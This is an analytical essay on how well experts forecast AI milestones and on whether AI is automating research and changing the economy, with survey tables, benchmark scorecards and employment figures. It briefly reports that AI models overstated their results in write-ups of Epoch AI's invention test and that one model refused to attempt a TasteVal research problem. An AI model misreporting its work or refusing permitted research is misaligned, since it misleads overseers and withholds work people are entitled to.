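Most of the forecasters' mistakes were to expect too much progress on video games and too little on language and code. AI had done four of the eight tasks to which they gave at least an even chance. The other four were three video-game tasks and folding laundry. AI had also done six of the 24 tasks they thought less likely, and five of those six involved language or code.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the same forecasts with those from the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions. The dates below are median answers, so they can differ from the combined forecasts. In 2016, for example, the median answer for the essay was 2023, while the combined forecast was 2026.

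| Task | Expected in 2016 | Expected in 2022 | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best *Angry Birds* players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
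| Fold laundry | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The date of the essay milestone depends a little on who is judging. Rethink Priorities counted it as unmet in February 2023, partly because a teacher had given two of ChatGPT's history essays no more than 9 out of 20. By that summer, GPT-4 was getting better marks than undergraduates at the University of Reading.

The 2022 respondents did far worse than those of 2016. By Alexander's count, nine of the tasks came earlier than they expected and none came on time or late. AI could already do some of the tasks when they answered. ChatGPT did five more about three months after the survey, though respondents had expected those to take four to ten years. The order they expected correlated only weakly with the real one, at 0.1 to 0.2.

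Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that suits how hard a task sounds, regardless of when they are asked. If they always gave the same number of years, their forecasts would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas forecasts tied to fixed dates would not have moved. The forecast for the median task moved three years later. Grace and colleagues also found that 15 of the 18 tasks they compared had later dates in their newer surveys than in 2016, even though the forecast for HLMI had moved earlier. If Alexander is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky, because they said "about seven years" for a task that sounded moderately hard and that happened to be correct.

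### The slowest tasks from 2023

The four tasks that respondents in 2023 expected to take longest give a much harsher test.

| Task | Even chance by | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wire a new house | 2040 | No known demonstration |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 | Not shown |
| Routinely prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Mostly reached |
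| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Reached in September 2026 |

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came 24 years before the date in the table. The News International's *AI rumors spark frenzy over two Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours and that this cost millions of dollars. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

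Researchers' forecasts had not been getting more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for such a problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that its experts gave a median 10 percent chance by 2027 and 60 percent by 2040, but for an easier milestone, in which AI only had to "substantially assist". The panel's forecast was less badly wrong than the survey's, because an event with a 10 percent chance happens one time in ten.

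The survey required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and whether it did is disputed. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, some of the key ideas came from people and the milestone is not quite met as worded. That would perhaps justify moving the date of the achievement by months, but hardly by 24 years.

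Other results also support this point, so it doesn't depend on one proof. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems by October. Few people predicted this. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

The table lists publishable theorems as "mostly reached" because the survey's milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems. Solving an open problem doesn't meet that requirement, because someone else has already posed the question and thought it worth answering. AI now has an extraordinary record of answering mathematicians' questions, but it is less clear how good it is at finding new theorems worth proving.

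For the machine-learning paper milestone, a person gives the AI the research question in one sentence. Even so, expert reviewers rejected both papers in the July study of open-ended research, and there is no good evidence yet that newer models can do this reliably.

Respondents didn't expect a robot to wire a new house until 2040, so that milestone isn't late. No robot is known to have done it from a one-sentence instruction, and slow progress on laundry suggests that 2040 isn't an absurd guess.

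The two tasks that respondents expected last came before the two they expected first. With only four tasks, a random order would produce this reversal one time in six, so it doesn't prove that researchers rank difficulty backwards. The size of the error on mathematics is much more informative than the reversal.

### How one task came after "every task"

The 2023 forecasts put HLMI, when machines can do every task better than human workers, in 2047, three years before the Millennium problem in 2050. This odd order was visible before any of these results. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, but the simplest explanation for them is the way the survey worked.

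Averaging isn't to blame by itself. Suppose every respondent had answered both questions and had given the Millennium problem at least as high a chance as HLMI in each year. The average of their answers would then do the same:

if Mᵢ(t) ≥ Hᵢ(t) for every respondent *i*, then average M(t) ≥ average H(t)

Here M is the chance that the Millennium problem is solved by year *t*, and H is the chance that HLMI arrives by then. If everyone answers both questions and each person's answers are consistent, the average answers will be consistent too.

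Most respondents did not date both HLMI and the Millennium problem. Grace and colleagues asked each person about four of the 39 tasks, so only about 250 people dated the Millennium problem, compared with 1,714 who dated HLMI. If an optimist who expects everything within 20 years is asked about HLMI, and a pessimist who expects nothing for 60 years is asked about mathematics, the survey will put HLMI 40 years before one of its parts, although neither person has been inconsistent. The effect is far smaller with 250 people, but the difference to explain is only three years.

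Other details could also produce a difference of that size. Some respondents gave probabilities for set years, the last of which was 40 years away for HLMI but 50 for the tasks because of an old mistake that the team kept for consistency. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both involve judgment. Some respondents probably also gave inconsistent answers, since nothing prompted them to compare a task with HLMI.

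A combined forecast may therefore not match what any one person believes. It can be useful for estimating a single date, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. It is much less useful for estimating the order of two events a few years apart, or the gap between them, which is what the traditional view relies on these surveys for.

### Scorecards for other forecasters

Forecasters have done better when they looked one year ahead. Epoch AI's review of 2025 covers 421 people who predicted benchmark scores for the end of that year. The benchmarks test machine-learning research (RE-Bench), programming (SWE-bench Verified), cybersecurity (Cybench), computer use (OSWorld) and difficult mathematics (FrontierMath).

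| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects on business and public opinion. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected about 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

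Half of these forecasters expected HLMI by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that, since the forecasters were about right on the benchmarks, a naive reading would put the world on track for HLMI in 2030. But people who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the scores just as well, so the scores don't favor either group. The two groups disagree about what a high score means, and no benchmark result will resolve that disagreement.

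Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours article on AGI by 2030, compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd judged that even they were not far off, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

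Todd also grades his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, but it had reached 94 percent by September 2026. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having real new insights. That expectation about the order of milestones was wrong in the same direction as the surveys.

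He may be a little generous to company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled public predictions as correct, the one forecasting a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site chooses the predictions that attract the most attention, which are probably more extreme than most. Five predictions are also too few to say much about leaders as a group.

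### What an early, out-of-order milestone does to a forecast

The mathematics results let us test the three updating rules on a milestone that has arrived. In 2016 the combined forecasts put the essay 9.6 years away, publishable theorems 43.4 years away and HLMI 45 years away. AI wrote the essay in about year 7, and a forecaster could then have used each rule to revise the date for theorems. The theorems came in about year 10, and a forecaster can now use each rule to revise the date for HLMI.

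| Rule | Theorems, revised after the essay | HLMI, revised after the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gap | 2057 | 2028 |
| Common rate | 2048 | 2026 |
| Unrelated | 2059 | 2061 |
| What happened | 2026 | Not reached |

All three rules would have dated the theorems more than 20 years too late. The common-rate rule came closest, but it would now predict HLMI this year, even though no robot can wire a house. All three only shift or shrink the original gaps between milestones, which assumes those gaps were roughly right. They were wrong if a task arrives decades early and before tasks that sounded easier.

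By definition, HLMI arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task, and removing mathematics from the list doesn't change the forecasts for the others. Of the four slow tasks, the latest one remaining is the machine-learning paper, forecast for 2042. A forecaster who trusted the other dates would therefore move the HLMI forecast at most five years earlier than 2047.

But the error on mathematics is also a reason to trust the other dates less. It casts the most doubt on the forecast for the paper, since a system that can find deep proofs already has some of the abilities research requires, and less on the forecast for wiring, which depends on robots. When a milestone arrives early and out of order, forecasters should move their dates for closely related tasks much earlier and their dates for unrelated tasks only slightly earlier. They should also be less certain of all these dates,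 allowing for both earlier and later arrivals.

People who named the milestone in advance should change their views more than others. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed to start worrying about an AI takeover if AI solved a Millennium problem. He has no patience with people who, now that AI has solved one, say it would take some other feat to change their minds. He is right that they should count it as some evidence. But some of them chose that milestone because they thought a machine would first need nearly every other human ability, and they have now learned that it doesn't. They should worry more than they did before, though perhaps less than they said they would.

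These results count most against the traditional view. Nearly all of its forecast 35-year gap lay between the essay and publishable mathematics, but that step took about three years. If a gap of decades is still to be expected, the delay would have to come from something else, most plausibly physical work or research without clear answers.

Two other views got the order right. Erdil, reasoning from Moravec's paradox, expected AI to take over abstract work long before plumbing, and forecasters who think AI research will soon be automated expected mathematics and coding to come first. Their forecasts of what happens next differ by many years, and the order alone can't show which is right. The order gives less support to the claim that AGI is already here. AI has arguably reached the highest of Chen and colleagues' three tiers while still failing at work that many graduate students do, so an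 impressive result is evidently a poor guide to what else a model can do.

The Navier–Stokes proof is also hard to reconcile with treating the software time horizon as a limit on AI in general. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 work years. At the time, the best models could complete software tasks of about a week. OpenAI used an internal model stronger than its public ones, which may explain part of the gap. It may also be possible to break even a very large problem into short pieces, as Cotra suspects of many software projects, if the agents can check each piece.

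### The milestone to watch

Of the pending tasks, writing a machine-learning paper would best distinguish the views. It needs no robot, so failure couldn't be blamed on poor dexterity. Unlike a proof, a paper can't be checked automatically, so success would show that AI's skill extends beyond problems with definite answers. The views also imply different dates. The 2023 survey's forecast is 2042. If a paper takes a researcher 500 hours, a time horizon that starts at 40 hours and doubles every four months would reach that length in early 2028, at 50 percent success. Those who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 must also expect good papers by then, while Kapoor and colleagues, who see a large and growing gap between checkable and open-ended work, have reason to expect a longer wait.

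Suppose a forecaster thinks two explanations of the mathematics results are equally likely. Either AI is advancing faster than expected across all intellectual work, or mathematics was easier for AI than people thought. Suppose also that AI has a 60 percent chance of passing the paper test by the end of 2027 under the first explanation and a 10 percent chance under the second. If AI passes by then, the probability of the first explanation rises from 50 to 86 percent, and if it doesn't, the probability falls to 31 percent. Whether AI can wire a house by then would be much weaker evidence, because that is very unlikely under both explanations.

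Conference reviewers can be lenient or careless, so one accepted paper would be weak evidence. A participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* suggested a harder test that depends less on luck. AI would have to propose a new method of post-training, the stage that follows training on text prediction, and show that it works on a model of about 30 billion parameters. Other developers could then test the method by using it themselves.

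## Is reasoning skill turning into automated research and economic change?

AI's reasoning skill is automating research much faster than it is changing the economy. At one leading AI company, AI writes nearly all the code, and in some tests it chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts do. It still hasn't matched people at inventing new methods. AI companies' revenue is growing extremely fast, but national employment figures have barely changed.

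Research takes several skills. Somebody has to have an idea, choose experiments that would test it, and do the engineering needed to run them. Results that seem to contradict each other can therefore both be right. In October 2026, AI was more than twice as efficient as experts in one test, while in another it achieved 15 percent or less of what human researchers had.

### Engineering

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The Decoder puts the second-quarter figure at eight times. Such a large jump in three months probably reflects growth in the amount of code AI writes more than growth in the useful work it does.

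Even if all the code were useful, research would not speed up by the same factor. If coding takes a share *c* of a project's time and becomes *m* times faster, then

speed-up of the project = 1 / (1 − c + c/m)

If coding takes half of a project's time, coding eight times faster makes the project 1.8 times faster. Coding 45 times faster makes it just under twice as fast, and even instant coding would only double its speed, because the other half of the time goes into deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean.

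AI agents also did the engineering for the two rejected papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem except one bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the 11 coauthors who had predicted how the agents would fail expected them to get stuck on errors.

### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the choice of experiments separately from the coding. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research. A sample problem, which they published but did not use, asks for the best training set of 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text. The model being tested could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran each experiment on a single chip, with a limit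 of 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human researchers worked under the same rules, at least two to a problem, and the best attempt at each problem became the standard for the models:

compute multiplier = chip time the best expert needed / chip time the model needed to reach the same score

If an expert needs 20 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay. But the 24 experts were split among eight problems, or about three per problem, and the best of three is easier to beat than the best of 24. The average also leaves out one problem, which the model refused to attempt. Multipliers often differed enormously between problems, so the average doesn't mean that the model beat the best expert on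 every problem.

The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both trends can hold because progress slows during a run. An expert may spend the last 20 hours gaining a few points, so a model with slightly better judgment can reach the expert's score in half the time and still finish only a little ahead. The faster trend matters to a company that wants the same results sooner, but the slower one matters more if it needs results that nobody has achieved.

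Each problem also had a clear score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had known the rule, and with only four problems, the drop was not statistically significant.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic has a small test of that kind of judgment, TASTE, with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with its preferred answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

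When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's other estimates, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the skills they didn't test are improving as fast as the ones they did.

### Having a new idea

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested invention more directly. It asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

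Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such methods. One method is also a small sample. Tests of this kind soon become less useful because, once a method is published, later models may have been trained on descriptions of it.

Other evidence supports this. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tested 18 models in 153 autonomous research runs without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the winning entries all resembled published ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI submitted in TasteVal. It classified some as tuning a known method, some as combining known parts and a few as modifying a part, but none as inventing one.

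None of the human experts' solutions in TasteVal contained an invention either. About 72 percent combined known parts, 20 percent tuned a recipe and 8 percent modified something. So the absence of inventions may only mean that the problems didn't require them within 40 hours of chip time.

This weakness matters more if AI progress requires many new ideas, but nobody has measured well how many it requires. If most progress comes from combining and tuning known methods, AI could greatly speed up research without inventing anything important. If progress depends on occasional inventions like the one in Epoch's test, people will remain a bottleneck until AI can produce those too.

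### A whole research project

The study of the two rejected papers tested all these skills at once. Two teams with unpublished papers each gave an AI agent their research question, and members of each team later reviewed the resulting paper as they would a conference submission. The agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and additional money for chips. The reviewers scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

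The agents started with ideas similar to the human researchers', then abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One had planned to spend at least 36 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An automated reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Apparently, they couldn't think of something better even when they had a fair description of what was wrong.

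The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. But a third attempt, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

The agents that wrote the rejected papers ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal. The model was therefore nearly as efficient as the best expert when someone gave it a problem and a score, but its papers were unpublishable when it had to decide what would count as an answer.

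| Evidence | What people supplied | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code | Direction and review | Wrote over 90 percent of code contributions |
| TasteVal | A problem, a score and a second model to do the coding | On average, needed less than half the best expert's chip time for the same score |
| Epoch AI's test | A goal and a budget for experiments | Achieved 15 and 2 percent of a human method's gain |
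| The rejected papers | A research question and a budget | Did the engineering but found no publishable answer |

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, fits this pattern. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its July work records into categories. Claude then investigated how employees did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously.

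"Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. People still choose the goals, the task AI did worst at in the tests. Anthropic also relies on its own model to grade its AI's role, so the growth since February is more informative than the exact percentage.

### How much faster research has become

METR's investigation at Anthropic provides the best estimate of how this affects the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would be multiplying the earlier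 pace by about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The index consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so faster growth on it might not extend to vaguer work. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

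Still, the size of this acceleration surprised well-informed people. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. So far, most of the acceleration comes from AI helping people. Globaia, summarizing METR's findings, says that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers there describe "signs of life".

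### What transformation would look like in economic statistics

For most of history the world economy grew by a small fraction of 1 percent a year. It now grows by about 3 percent, which doubles output in 23 years. If AI raised growth tenfold, to 30 percent, output would double in less than three years. No large economy is growing at close to that rate.

The earlier signs would be subtler. A rough rule for the effect of a new technology is

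gain in productivity ≈ share of all costs affected × proportion of those costs saved

If AI halved the cost of tasks that make up 4 percent of the economy's costs, productivity would rise by about 2 percent, or half a percentage point a year if spread over four years. That gain would be hard to see in national figures, because American output per hour usually grows by 1 to 3 percent a year and its growth rate varies by more than half a point from one year to the next. Halving the cost of tasks that make up half the economy's costs would raise productivity by at least 25 percent, which would show clearly in those figures.

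So far, the clearest measurements of AI's effect on productivity come from particular jobs. METR found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down, while newer ones appear to speed them up. The measured speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times is probably too low, but it is limited to one occupation and far from transformative by itself.

### Building AI and using it

Much of AI's visible effect on the economy comes from building data centers. Construction adds to output and employment even if nobody finds a good use for the finished data center, and the effect fades when construction stops. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) puts the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. The 2026 increase of roughly $315 billion equals about 1 percent of the American economy, but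 it adds less than that to American growth because some of the money goes to foreign sites and imported chips.

Building AI and using it also affect jobs differently. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment linked to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month.

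The layoff count could be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than falling sales. Another may use AI to avoid replacing people who leave, which a count of layoffs would miss. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

AI has had little visible effect on national unemployment. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), compared with 3.5 percent when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Hiring has stalled, but interest rates and many other things affect it. A 4.0 percent rate rules out mass replacement of workers so far, but not smaller effects, since many people who lose one job take another.

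Call centers are a better place to look, because chatbots can do much of the work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) finds that employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, so AI is a plausible but unproven cause. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who leave call centers find other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The Philippine industry, however, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). Worldwide, employment has fallen by about 2 percent a year, which is ordinary for a declining industry but slow for a job so exposed to AI.

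### Revenue

Revenue has changed far more than employment. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Part of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would accelerate even if each company's growth rate stayed constant.

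OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined revenue of $30.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. Eightfold growth would bring that to about $240 billion by the end of 2026, or just over 1 percent of the roughly $20 trillion that people earn from work they could do at home. If revenue then kept growing eightfold each year, it would pass $20 trillion in early 2029, or in mid-2030 if it grew 3.5-fold each year. Either growth will slow well before then or the economy will have changed enormously.

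AI revenue is a better measure of how much AI is used than construction spending is, but it is still a rough one. Todd points out that competition from open models can keep prices well below what AI is worth to customers. On the other hand, when a start-up spends its investors' money on AI, revenue rises, but this isn't evidence that AI has made anything cheaper to produce.

### How far each link has moved

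| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at choosing experiments (best expert = 1) | 0.03 (GPT-4, 2023) | 2.3 (Opus 5.5, 2026) |
| Anthropic's research and development led by Claude | Under 1 percent (February 2026) | 26 percent (August 2026) |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | About 1.9 (since October 2025) |
| Frontier AI companies' revenue | About $2 billion a year (end of 2023, implied by later growth) | $30.4 billion a year (end of 2025) |
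| US unemployment | 3.5 percent (March 2023) | 4.0 percent (November 2026) |
| Global call center employment | Peak (December 2023) | 5.3 percent below peak (2026) |

In 2023, GPT-4 could already write a good student essay, but it was about 3 percent as efficient as an expert at choosing experiments. The first link, from reasoning to research, has therefore changed greatly since AI reached human-level writing in short pieces, although the pace of progress changed mostly within the past year. The second link, from capable AI to a changed economy, has barely begun to show outside the AI industry. Slow adoption could explain this, as could the weaknesses in open-ended work seen in the research tests.

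For research, the most useful measurement would be Epoch's test, repeated regularly with human methods invented after each model's training ended. AI that repeatedly achieved all of the human gain, up from 15 percent, would have the skill that is now most clearly missing. A rise in the share of code that AI writes would be much less informative, because that share is already over 90 percent and people still supply the ideas.

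Economic transformation would show up in output per hour in industries that use a lot of AI but don't build it. Revelio's figures cover only employment, but if call centers now resolve as many problems as they did at their peak, each worker is resolving 5.6 percent more. Gains of that size over three years are unremarkable. Gains of 20 or 30 percent a year across many such industries, with prices falling and quality holding up, would be strong evidence that the transformation had started.
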